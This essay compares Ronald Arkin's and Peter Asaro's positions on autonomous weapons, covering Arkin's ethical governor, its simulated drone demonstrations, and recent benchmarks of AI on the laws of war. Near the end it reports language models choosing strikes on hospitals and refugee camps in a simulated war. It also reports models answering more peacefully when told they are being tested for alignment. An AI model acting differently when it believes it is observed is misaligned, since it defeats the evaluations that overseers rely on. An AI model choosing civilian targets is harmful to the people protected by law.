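# Peter Asaro and Ronald Arkin on whether autonomous weapons can be ethical

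## Who the two men are, what they disagree about and where they have met

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, disagree about whether armies should ever use weapons that choose their own targets. Arkin thinks that engineers could eventually build such weapons to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and that this would save civilian lives. Asaro thinks a human has to judge each use of lethal force, no matter how well machines have performed.

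Both men took up the question while the American armed forces were buying large numbers of robots. *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (Dabringer 2010), a book of interviews from the Austrian defence ministry, reports that those forces had 167 unmanned aircraft in 2001 and more than seven thousand in 2010. Some of these aircraft carried weapons, but people still aimed and fired them. Arkin and Asaro were arguing about what would happen if people stopped doing so.

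### Arkin

Arkin earned his doctorate in 1987 with a thesis on robot navigation and soon afterwards founded Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Laboratory. Some of his work was civilian, such as helping Sony give artificial emotions to its robot dog, AIBO. He told Dabringer that he turned to ethics because his and his colleagues' research was moving onto the battlefield remarkably fast. In 2004 he went to a symposium on robot ethics in San Remo, where he heard speakers from the Vatican and from Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement. Then, at a Defense Department workshop, he watched a video of soldiers in combat. He called it a "tipping point" because he wanted robots to make better decisions than those soldiers had.

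The US Army Research Office paid for the study that followed. Arkin studied whether robots could reduce civilian casualties, ideally without performing worse on the mission. He produced a mathematical framework, a design for a robot's control software and some initial simulation tests, which he gathered in his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The best-known part of the design is the ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed lethal action and blocks any that would break its coded rules.

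Arkin has been fairly modest about the result. In his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he described the work as "baby-steps" and said it was far from anything an army could field. He also told Dabringer that he had future, openly declared wars in mind, and that such robots did not belong in places with many civilians, which rules out much counterinsurgency. He still has a reputation as the spokesman for killer robots, although he wrote "I abhor warfare" to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution in May 2014.

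### Asaro

Asaro trained in both philosophy and computing. He wrote his dissertation on the history of cybernetic brain models, the early attempts to explain minds by building machines, and he has also worked on neural networks, language processing and robot vision. In 2001 he made a documentary, *Love Machine*, about what it would take to build a robot that could love someone. The film led to an invitation to write a paper on robot ethics, and he told Dabringer that he was dissatisfied with what he read for it. People in the new field were using computers to work out problems in ethics, while he wanted rules that would keep "real robots from doing real harm to real people". Such harm seemed most likely in military research, which was also getting most of the money.

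In September 2009 Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Shortly afterwards the four issued a mission statement, which Asaro quotes in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). In it they asked governments to start discussing a prohibition on autonomous weapons, and declared that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Asaro became the committee's vice-chair and still held the post when he gave "Ban them" as his short answer to the spread of these weapons, on the Carnegie Council podcast *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020).

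Both men are familiar with the technology and with its ethics. Arkin sat on ethics committees in his profession and taught a course on robots and society, and Asaro knows how the software works. Both also worried that others might misuse their work. Asaro warned that a philosopher's writing might help someone justify a terrible new weapon. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, a 2009 magazine article, Arkin listed among the objections to his project that the military might co-opt it to serve other political ends.

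### The law they both appeal to

International humanitarian law, which lawyers also call the laws of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Both men accept it as the standard, so a reader needs to know a few of its terms.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker must not strike even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

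Asaro gave Dabringer the example of Afghanistan, where, he said, nearly every household kept a gun, and a man who heard shooting in the street would naturally come out carrying his. A soldier on a raid who sees this man has to decide whether he is a fighter or a frightened householder, which is a question of distinction. A real fighter shooting from a house with a family inside is a lawful target, but an officer thinking of bombing the house must still weigh the family's lives against what the bomb would gain. No treaty specifies how much military gain justifies a given number of civilian deaths. The harm would probably be excessive if the patrol could simply walk away from a lone gunman, but it may not be if he has wounded soldiers pinned down in the open.

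The principle of military necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires. Arkin lists it in his 2013 essay among the existing limits on autonomous weapons, along with distinction, proportionality and the avoidance of unnecessary suffering.

Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its people may use force in a given mission. They change from one operation to the next, and a commander can make them stricter than the law. They can also be bad. Asaro thought that in the Afghan raids, orders that let commandos kill civilians who posed a threat by carrying guns helped explain why so many people with no quarrel with the Americans died.

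Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes in a 2017 collection from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) that attackers must also take precautions, including calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the likely harm excessive. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

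### What counts as an autonomous weapon

People who argue about autonomous weapons often turn out to be picturing different machines. Arkin and Asaro mostly are not.

Arkin uses what he calls a roboticist's definition of autonomy. A machine is autonomous if, once someone has given it a task, it can pick out and attack a target without further human intervention. He sets aside the philosopher's sense of the word, in which an autonomous being has free will and moral agency. He does not think robots have either.

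Asaro defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can target and start using potentially lethal force without direct human supervision or involvement in the decision. He ties this to the "kill chain", the US Air Force's name for the six steps of an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A machine can find and track without being an autonomous weapon, but it becomes one if it carries out the targeting or engaging step without direct human control.

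These definitions are nearly the same. The machine selects and attacks a target, and nobody decides on that particular attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the report of an expert meeting, gives a similar working definition but notes that governments have not agreed on one. So the two men are discussing the same kind of weapon, which Arkin wants to make behave lawfully and Asaro wants to ban.

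Both definitions exclude remotely piloted drones. A Predator or a Reaper can take off, land, follow waypoints and circle a spot on its own, but a person chooses the target and fires. Asaro, however, applies his definition to the whole system. If a computer on one continent used a drone's pictures to direct a missile from somewhere else, with no person involved, the drone, computer and missile would together be an autonomous weapon, even though the drone itself had not changed.

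The two men still differ over which borderline systems count as autonomous weapons. Arkin says autonomous weapons already exist, and includes anti-tank mines, the Patriot missile system and Phalanx, a naval gun system that can search for, track and fire on incoming threats by itself. Asaro treats mines and some automatic defences as precursors, and would leave borderline cases such as missile defence to treaty negotiators. This difference matters for drafting a ban but much less for the question of principle, since both mainly have in mind machines that would themselves decide whether to fire on people.

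The phrase "human in the loop" is more likely to mislead. Strictly, it means that a person must decide on each attack before it happens. Arkin used it more loosely when he told Dabringer that humans would stay in the loop at a "highly supervisory level", such as when they order a robot to take a building with whatever force is necessary. A robot carrying out that order would choose whom to shoot, which would make it an autonomous weapon by both Asaro's definition and Arkin's own.

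### The exchange in print

Arkin set out his position first, in a 2007 technical report for Georgia Tech. He presented it in three parts at conferences in Palo Alto, Amsterdam and Memphis in early 2008.

In 2009 both men wrote for the same special section of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, a journal for engineers, as did Sharkey and Sparrow. Asaro's "Modeling the Moral User", published in the year's first issue, was about robots that people operate from a distance. It considered Arkin's governor as one of several ways to design such robots ethically. Arkin acknowledged that many of his colleagues in the section opposed him. He listed eleven objections to his project without attributing them to anyone and said he was confident that the other authors would raise them in more detail, which suggests he had not yet seen their articles.

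The Austrian book of 2010 contains separate interviews with Asaro and Arkin. Asaro said the questions reached him just after the fortieth anniversary of the Moon landing, so he probably answered them in the summer or autumn of 2009, around the time he helped found ICRAC. He discussed Arkin at some length and without hostility, telling Dabringer, "I rather like Arkin's concept of the ethical governor." But he rejected the claim that a robot with a governor could outperform a human in general. Arkin did not mention Asaro in his interview.

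Asaro set out his legal argument in full in 2012, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He described Arkin's plan to turn the laws of war into program code as the most ambitious proposal of its kind, and cited the 2007 report and the 2009 book. He also devoted much of the article to criticizing two legal scholars, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who had opposed a ban, arguing that the technology was coming anyway.

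Arkin's 2013 essay comes closest to a reply to Asaro, though it answers arguments that Asaro shared with many other people. In a footnote, Arkin named ICRAC, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Article 36 among those seeking a ban, which he thought premature; he preferred a moratorium. He did not cite Asaro's article. Most of the direct engagement in print therefore came from Asaro, who read Arkin closely and answered him.

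### Where they have met

Arkin's best-known public debates were with two of Asaro's co-founders, Sparrow and Sharkey, so it is easy to credit Asaro with things he did not say. On 18 November 2013 Arkin debated Sparrow at Georgia Tech, Arkin's own university, on whether lethal autonomous robots are ethical. The university put the recording online (Georgia Tech, *TechDebate on Lethal Autonomous Robots on YouTube*, 2013). On 13 May 2014 Arkin debated Sharkey at the United Nations in Geneva, before diplomats at the first multilateral meeting on such weapons. Siegel looked for a video the next day and found none (*Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN*, 2014).

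Arkin and Asaro had both attended a meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva from 26 to 28 March that year. Twenty-one governments sent experts, and thirteen independent specialists also attended. The ICRC published summaries of Arkin's talk on the ethical restraint of lethal robots and Asaro's talk on the ethical issues. The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so if the two men argued there, participants may not attribute the words to them.

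Asaro also spoke at the UN meeting in May, on the morning after the Sharkey debate. The fullest account is Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014). Her notes are detailed, but she was not neutral, because she coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that wanted a ban. Sharkey mainly told the delegates that machines could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, while Asaro told them that the Geneva Conventions have human judgment built into them, so better sensors would not answer his objection. Wareham names the people who questioned Arkin, and Asaro is not among them. The American delegation did raise Arkin's challenge in Asaro's session, asking how the ethics would change if such weapons reduced civilian casualties, but Wareham records no answer.

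The only broadcast to have both men as guests is *Killer robots*, an hour-long radio programme from WHYY in Philadelphia. The other guest was George Zarkadakis, a writer and AI engineer. It aired a week after thousands of people, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, had signed an open letter against an arms race in autonomous weapons. The station credited the letter to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, for which Asaro was a spokesman, but the Future of Life Institute had published it. Asaro (2015), in *Killer robots*, reposted the station's notice on a Stanford website, with a link that dates the programme to 4 August 2015. WHYY lists a recording of 48 minutes and 44 seconds, but no transcript or summary of what either man said.

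## How the ethical governor works and what Asaro made of it

Arkin took the governor's name from the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it can change or block a proposed attack. By 2009 Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, had built a prototype and tried it on a simulated armed drone.

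### From a proposed attack to permission to fire

Suppose the drone's controller proposes to bomb a group of soldiers. The governor first turns information from the sensors, the mission orders and any outside intelligence into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It repeats this step for every proposal.

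The identification also has to be certain enough. The perception software labels each possible target, for instance as a combatant or a noncombatant, and attaches a measure of certainty, λ. Whoever prepares the mission sets a threshold, τ. If λ is below τ, the drone is not allowed to attack, though it could move to get a better look.

Next come the rules. Arkin's team stored each one as a small record, with a logical condition, a description for the operator to read and a switch that turns the rule on or off. Rules from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them takes "two-key" permission. Rules of engagement go into short-term memory because they change with the mission. The team spelled out one rule in full, a prohibition that protects cultural property:

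`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

"Discriminated" here means identified. If the drone has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark, the whole condition is true, so the drone may not attack.

The governor permits an attack only if every active prohibition is false and at least one active obligation, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", is true. A soldier could lawfully shoot once the first condition is met, but if nothing requires the attack, the drone holds its fire and carries on with the mission. It fires only where somebody has already written an order to fire, and it lacks a soldier's discretion to spare a lawful target. If the target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the governor treats him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

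An attack that passes all these tests still has to be proportionate. The governor selects the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks every release point from which that weapon would destroy it. It discards any point that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage from releasing the weapon at each of the others, and keeps the point with the lowest total. If that total is too high, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon gives an acceptable total, the governor does not allow the attack.

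The team's procedure tries weapons from most to least effective and stops at the first one with a tolerable release point. The governor finds the least harmful way to use that weapon, but a less effective weapon might do less harm.

### The harm table

Arkin's team made a table of how much harm is tolerable. It turns military necessity, a legal principle about the purpose of force, into a priority score for each target, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The columns give the expected collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians and their property.

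| Target priority | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The team called these values purely hypothetical. Priorities 3 and 4 have the same limits, and priority 5 has none.

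### The cemetery and the convoy

For the demonstrations, the simulated drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The team set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. The area had no known high-value targets, and the team gave the enemy units there a priority of 2.

In one scenario, the drone finds enemy troops at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposes an attack. The governor determines that the target is identified, inside a kill zone and near a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies. It blocks the attack and reports which rule it used.

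In the other scenario, the drone detects an enemy convoy with a hospital just to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and the rule that enemy convoys must be engaged requires it. The governor searches for a release point for the GBU-12. By the team's invented figures, this bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, damages buildings within 500 feet and can kill civilians within 2,000 feet. The governor rejects a point from which the blast would damage the hospital, and damaging the apartment building is also forbidden. It finds a point that spares both buildings and keeps expected civilian deaths low, but the people in the taxi may die. Priority 2 permits low collateral damage, so the drone attacks.

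By then people had already made the most important judgment. They had decided that the convoy was worth a 2, that the likely deaths in the taxi counted as "low", and that a target worth a 2 justified them. If the convoy had been a 1, the governor would have forbidden the same attack. Arkin's team made these choices in the demonstration; in a real war they would presumably fall to commanders and their lawyers, perhaps weeks earlier. The governor worked out where to drop the bomb, and nobody had to judge whether destroying this convoy justified the likely deaths in this taxi. The governor could not wait for the taxi to drive off, because it searched over weapons and release points but not over time. A Hellfire, with a civilian damage radius of 20 feet, might have spared the taxi, but it had a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, and the governor had stopped searching once it reached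 the bomb.

The two scenarios also treat nearness differently. The troops were completely protected because they were near a cemetery, but the convoy near a hospital was not, because the governor checked only whether the blast would damage the building. Either reading may be defensible. But the legal text attached to the cultural rule prohibits attacks on cultural property, while the code prohibits attacks on anything near it. That change was a designer's decision, as was treating a cemetery as a cultural landmark.

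The demonstrations show that the mechanism can block or move an attack, but not how well it would work in a war. The team assumed that accurate identification would be possible, and called this a major assumption. Fleischman (2015), in *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons*, recalls that in 1999 NATO pilots over Kosovo bombed buses full of refugees because they mistook them for Serbian tanks. A governor given the same wrong identification would not have counted any refugees. The two staged runs, which used made-up weapon figures, also don't show how the governor compares with human pilots, since no pilot faced the same choices.

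Arkin acknowledged in his 2013 essay that there might be far better approaches than his own. He wrote that "profound technological challenges" remained, including identifying targets on the spot and recognizing people who are out of the fight.

### What Asaro liked and what he rejected

In *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, his 2010 interview with Dabringer, Asaro found the governor compatible with keeping humans in the loop. He also conceded to Arkin, as critics of autonomous weapons often don't, that for any well-defined and formalized case, a programmer who works at it long enough can probably get a computer to do better than a person. But he rejected the step from such cases to war in general, because there will always be situations unlike the ones the designers had in mind.

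The governor doesn't fire by default, which partly protects against unforeseen situations. If a situation fits none of its obligations, the drone flies on. But an unforeseen situation may fit an obligation when nobody has written the prohibition that should override it. For example, the drivers of an enemy convoy might have agreed over the radio to hand over their prisoners at the next crossroads. The vehicles are correctly identified and in the kill zone, and convoys must be engaged, so the drone attacks unless someone has written a rule for this case. Arkin's answer was to keep such robots to narrow, well-specified situations, which he called bounded morality. That would reduce the number of surprises, but somebody would still have to recognize when a situation was no longer narrow.

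Asaro also complained that ethical rules in the governor are a "black box", a sealed module that engineers can install without considering the context in which people make ethical decisions. He made the same complaint about the work of Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot then at MIT, who wanted engineers to agree on values, such as limiting civilian deaths, and compare designs against those values. Asaro said that people deliberate, considering a situation from several sides before deciding what is right. He asked whether a gun that won't fire at innocent people makes its owner more ethical, or only less likely to shoot them.

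Arkin could fairly reply that his aim was to reduce civilian deaths and that he never said the robot would be a moral agent. Asaro's objection is stronger when it concerns who interprets the rules. He argued that robots can't do the interpretation the rules require, so designers must build in their own, based on assumptions that may not hold in the field. The cemetery rule is a small example. Rules of engagement are even harder to interpret because they are sometimes vague or inconsistent, and even soldiers don't always know how to apply them.

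Asaro was most sceptical about proportionality. He argued that the methods some theorists propose for putting numbers on civilian lives and military targets "treat humans as oracles of value judgements" and supply no independent way to reach the values. This criticism fits the harm table well, because its numbers come from people. The governor can apply them very consistently, but Asaro would not trust an algorithm to extend them to a new situation.

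The governor might also give people an excuse. If commanders send a robot to destroy a building and accept responsibility for whatever is inside, Asaro thought it mattered little whether they used a robot or a missile. He worried that the building could turn out to be a school and nobody would answer for it, because everyone had relied on a safety mechanism that was supposed to prevent this. Arkin's design tries to address the problem by running the governor's procedure only while somebody has assumed responsibility, and in the 2013 essay Arkin insists that a human must always bear it. But software cannot settle whether a court would hold that person responsible.

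### "Modeling the Moral User"

Asaro wanted engineers to help the person who fires make better ethical decisions. Asaro (2009) started from the point that the design of any remotely operated weapon affects how its users make those decisions. In the interview he proposed that researchers first study how operators decide to kill, including what information they use and what part emotion, empathy and stress play. Engineers would then build systems around the findings. If operators have too much information, the system should filter and organize it. If they can't tell which reports to trust, it should show when and how each one was obtained and how reliable it is. He hoped this would make weapons harder to use unethically, because users would better understand what firing would do.

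In this scheme, the governor would warn an operator who was about to kill someone wrongly, and the operator would have to override the warning to go ahead. Asaro generalized the idea in 2012, arguing that if a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, or find the least harmful way to hit a target, armies should use it to advise soldiers.

Asaro's system is closer to Arkin's design than it may look, because Arkin also let an operator override the governor and had it report possible violations. But Arkin's robot goes ahead with an attack that passes the checks unless a person intervenes. In Asaro's system, a person has to start the attack, and a warning stops it until that person decides to continue.

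Dabringer pointed out that operators may soon have more information than a human can handle in the time available. Asaro recognised the argument from supporters of the American "Star Wars" missile defence plan, who had said that people were too slow to respond to a nuclear attack, so the response should be automatic. He answered that a system built for one very unlikely emergency can malfunction on many ordinary days. He thought these malfunctions may be the greater danger, and preferred to accept human fallibility.

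That answers the case for removing the operator, but it doesn't show that advisory use works. Operators can defer to a machine that is only supposed to advise them. Fleischman gives the example of the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after a mix-up of radar tags in the ship's information system helped them mistake the plane for an attacker. Asaro admitted that nobody yet understood very well how people make these decisions. At this point his alternative, like the governor, was still a research programme.

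### The charge of a smoke-screen

Other critics were much less friendly. Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, called research on the governor immoral and an "ethical smoke-screen" that makes developing autonomous weapons look legitimate. He thought engineers should refuse to take part, as the computer scientist David Parnas had when he withdrew from the Star Wars project.

Part of his case is technical. He cites Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who argued that such a machine would need a complete description of every relevant moral rule and fact. He also cites a thought experiment by Englert and colleagues, in which a robot must choose between two actions and provably cannot compute which is better, because the answer depends on the halting problem (no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop). This second argument has little force against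 Arkin's prototype, which evaluates a finite list of true-or-false conditions and doesn't search for the morally best action. A computer can always evaluate such a list. The first argument is more serious, because the prototype can give wrong answers if its conditions or facts are wrong or incomplete.

But Fleischman himself said that such arguments miss the main point. He would object even to a governor that worked perfectly, because it would make war seem clean enough to become permanent. He argued that weapons that save lives in each battle also make wars easier to start, so the killing might fall "in retail" but rise "in wholesale". He suspected that the research mainly soothed the consciences of the people paid to do it.

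The charge about consciences is hard to test and has little bearing on whether the governor would work. The charge about making wars easier to start is a serious argument, though it also applies to remotely piloted drones and most other things that keep soldiers out of danger. Arkin had acknowledged both the lower threshold for war and the risk of military co-option as objections before Fleischman wrote. He also said in 2013 that the discussion his research provoked was as important as the research itself, which seems inconsistent with using the research as a smoke-screen.

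### What became of the idea

Some of Arkin's defenders have kept his aim but moved away from his software. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay from 2023 or later, describes parts of the architecture as dated but argues that it would have prevented an atrocity, the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. According to the essay, a drone built to Arkin's model would not have fired on its own, because its rules would have included the coordinates of protected sites and a ban on attacking anything that displayed a red cross or red crescent. This is probably the best kind of case for a governor, since a hospital doesn't move and has a recognizable status. The governor would still depend on somebody loading the right coordinates, or on sensors that can recognize the emblem.

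The essay concedes Asaro's point that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. Its author is one of several researchers who want to add machine learning to Arkin's rules, training neural networks to acquire habits of moral response somewhat as children do. Arkin objects that a trained network can't reconstruct the reasons for its choice and that its operator can't reliably predict what it will do. Like Asaro, he is complaining of a black box, but he means that nobody can read what is inside, while Asaro meant that the contents had been cut off from their context. The essay replies that people are also unpredictable and mostly rationalize their moral choices afterwards. This reply seems weak when applied to weapons, because an army has to know what a weapon will do before it can lawfully use it.

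In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), writing from the US Military Academy at West Point, also casts doubt on coded rules, arguing that following the laws of war is much more demanding than it looks. The rules are of different kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about a situation as a whole. The governor does little of this work, because its logic uses true-or-false statements and somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as "near" or as a "landmark".

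The American military has meanwhile started funding a way to measure performance, which Arkin's demonstrations lacked. DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's research agency, announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. The contractors are to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. They are building software that generates many variations of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. ASIMOV is not a new governor, and DARPA says it is not building weapons or designing algorithms for autonomous systems. Its call for proposals had asked for a systematic breakdown of the values involved, methods of evaluation and a prototype system to carry them out.

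In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller describes ASIMOV as a 24-month programme in two phases and compares its benchmark to Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale for how mature a technology is. The contractors include Lockheed Martin, the University of New South Wales and a team that Saab leads with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two other contractors, CoVar and Kitware, are working with Duality AI (2025), which makes simulation software.

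A score of this kind could show whether a governor does better on hard cases than on easy ones, which two staged scenarios could not. It would also need its own version of the harm table, because someone has to decide the right answer when the taxi is parked beside the convoy. T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme, said when it began, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

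## Whether robots that break the law less often than soldiers should be used

Arkin built the governor because he thought soldiers behaved badly enough in war that machines might do better. He made his fullest case for this in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article from 2010. Together with his later essays, it gives roughly this argument:

1. Wars will continue.
2. Soldiers under the stress of combat break the laws of war, even when they have had training.
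3. Robots could eventually break those laws less often.
4. Fewer violations would mean fewer dead civilians.
5. So engineers should go on with the research, and if it succeeds, armies might even have a duty to use the robots.

Arkin expected robots to be more ethical than soldiers in comparable circumstances, though not perfectly ethical. To refute him, a critic has to show that robots would kill the wrong people more often than soldiers do, or that comparing robots with soldiers is a mistake. Showing that robots would sometimes kill the wrong people is not enough, because soldiers do that too.

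Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. But Arkin's argument also depends on the amount of fighting staying about the same once armies have the robots, which is much less certain.

### What the Iraq survey shows about soldiers

Arkin's main recent evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, which surveyed soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Arkin also quotes these results:

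| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

These answers are alarming, but they don't show how often troops killed anyone unlawfully. "Mistreating" meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. A man who thinks Iraqis deserve no respect may never shoot one. Troops could also have underreported abuse, since they had reasons to hide it. Their answers about reporting a comrade suggest that official records miss some killings, but don't show how many.

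The survey is better evidence about causes. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, and losing a team member was associated with more violations. That fits Arkin's view that combat stress leads to abuse. But when asked whether their superiors had clearly ruled out mistreating noncombatants, about one marine in three and more than one soldier in four did not say yes, which is a problem an army can fix without building robots. Asaro asked Dabringer why anyone would invest in the ethical performance of robots when people were still far better at it and could also improve.

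Arkin's other figures relate more directly to killing. In one study of Vietnam, all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures combine witnesses with killers, so a single massacre seen by a hundred men could add a hundred to the count.

Nobody in this debate denies that soldiers commit war crimes. But Arkin's third premise compares how often robots and soldiers break the law, and this evidence doesn't show how often soldiers do.

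### Why a robot might do better

Arkin's first argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint and the driver ignores an order to stop, a soldier who waits to find out whether the car holds a bomber or a frightened family may die. A robot can wait, because the army loses only a robot if the guess is wrong. Asaro accepts similar reasoning. He thought commando raids in Afghanistan killed more civilians than drones did partly because commandos were vulnerable and wanted to stay alive.

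Arkin adds that engineers can build robots without fear or anger and give them better sensors than people have, such as radar that works through walls. Robots could also combine reports from many sources faster than a person. They need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin's example is the Vincennes crew's mistake about the Iranian airliner. He also suggests that robots could watch the soldiers beside them and report violations, though an unarmed robot could do that just as well.

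Asaro replied in 2012 that remote operation already takes soldiers out of danger, and so relieves much of the psychological pressure on them, without handing the decision to kill to a machine. This is a good reply about soldiers' fear for their own lives, but a weaker one about their other failings. Arkin pointed out that drone crews had also been blamed for civilian deaths, and he worried that operators in Nevada could kill people in Afghanistan without feeling that they had. Asaro himself told Dabringer that distance reduces the moral weight people give to lethal decisions.

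Using robots that don't feel anger also won't prevent killings that anger didn't cause. Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that many of the worst atrocities were cold and systematic. They cite the British campaign in the Second Boer War, in which commanders measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. Arkin's own list of reasons people kill civilians includes forcing a population to comply and gaining a strategic advantage. He says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, which is true, but the people who write a robot's orders can still think this way.

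### What tests of current AI show

When Arkin and Asaro began arguing, the third premise was almost entirely a forecast. Researchers have since tested parts of it.

The first part is recognizing a target. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), image-recognition models typically do poorly on images unlike their training data, and nobody can test them on every scene they might meet. Some tests don't address distinction at all. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) put cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into one "vehicle" class to evaluate models trained on civilian pictures, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to tell a bus from a tank.

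*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 language models know the law, using 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules. The best two models averaged 95.4%. In one question, an attack on a significant target will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The model doesn't have to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive, as a commander would.

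Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *WARBENCH*. They asked nine models to plan a course of action in 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Military lawyers wrote checklists of what the law required, and three AI judges checked the plans against them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with 92% of the legal constraints, while the worst, a small model that runs on a laptop, complied with 31%. On a sample of 27 scenarios, each judge agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time, so a gap of a few points between models may mean little.

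Two of Li and colleagues' other results are relevant to Arkin's reasons. When they removed more than 40% of the information, the models often relied on whatever was left, such as troop numbers, instead of becoming cautious or asking for more. When reports conflicted, the models tended to pick one and ignore the other, which looks a lot like scenario fulfillment. A governor that holds fire below a certainty threshold might prevent some of these mistakes, but only if the system can detect its own uncertainty.

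Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had language models choose targets in a simulated air war. One model played all six countries for 14 turns, picking up to three actions per country each turn from a menu that included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini-2.5 chose at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its 30 runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama-3.1 in 66.7%. Such strikes were a small share of actions, and even Llama-3.1 averaged only 3.47 per run out of a possible 252 actions. The menu said what each target was, so misidentification can't explain these choices. The expected harm per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose as the crisis went on, even though the simulation involved no frightened or grieving soldiers.

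AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, and the scores will probably go up. Higher scores may still overstate how well the models would behave outside a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added a sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values. He asked about starting wars, not choosing targets, but a weapons tester would face the same problem.

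All of these scores measure models against a checklist, an answer key or a menu. To test Arkin's premise, someone would have to give soldiers and machines the same scenarios with the same information, and preferably put the soldiers under stress.

### Sparrow's assessment

Robert Sparrow is one of ICRAC's founders, so he is not neutral, but in *Robots and respect* (2016) he concedes more to Arkin than most critics do. He thinks robots might be better than people at telling lawful from unlawful targets in some restricted settings, such as fighting submarines, aircraft or tanks within a defined area. A submarine doesn't look much like anything civilian, and few civilians are nearby. He sees no such prospect for fighting insurgents or infantry in cities in the foreseeable future.

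Sparrow doesn't point out that the evidence about soldiers comes mostly from places where Arkin would not send robots. The troops in the Iraq survey were fighting an insurgency among civilians, as were many of those in Vietnam, and Arkin wants to keep robots out of most such wars. Robots therefore look most reliable where frightened or vengeful soldiers have few civilians to harm. Robots could still save lives in a conventional war fought near towns, but the survey provides little evidence of how soldiers behave in such a war.

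Sparrow also rejects the idea that robots need only do better than humans. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no defence that other soldiers kill three. He argues that people can reasonably demand perfect compliance with the law from soldiers, even though soldiers seldom achieve it. He also argues that using a machine known to fall short of this makes sense only if the number of dead civilians is all that matters.

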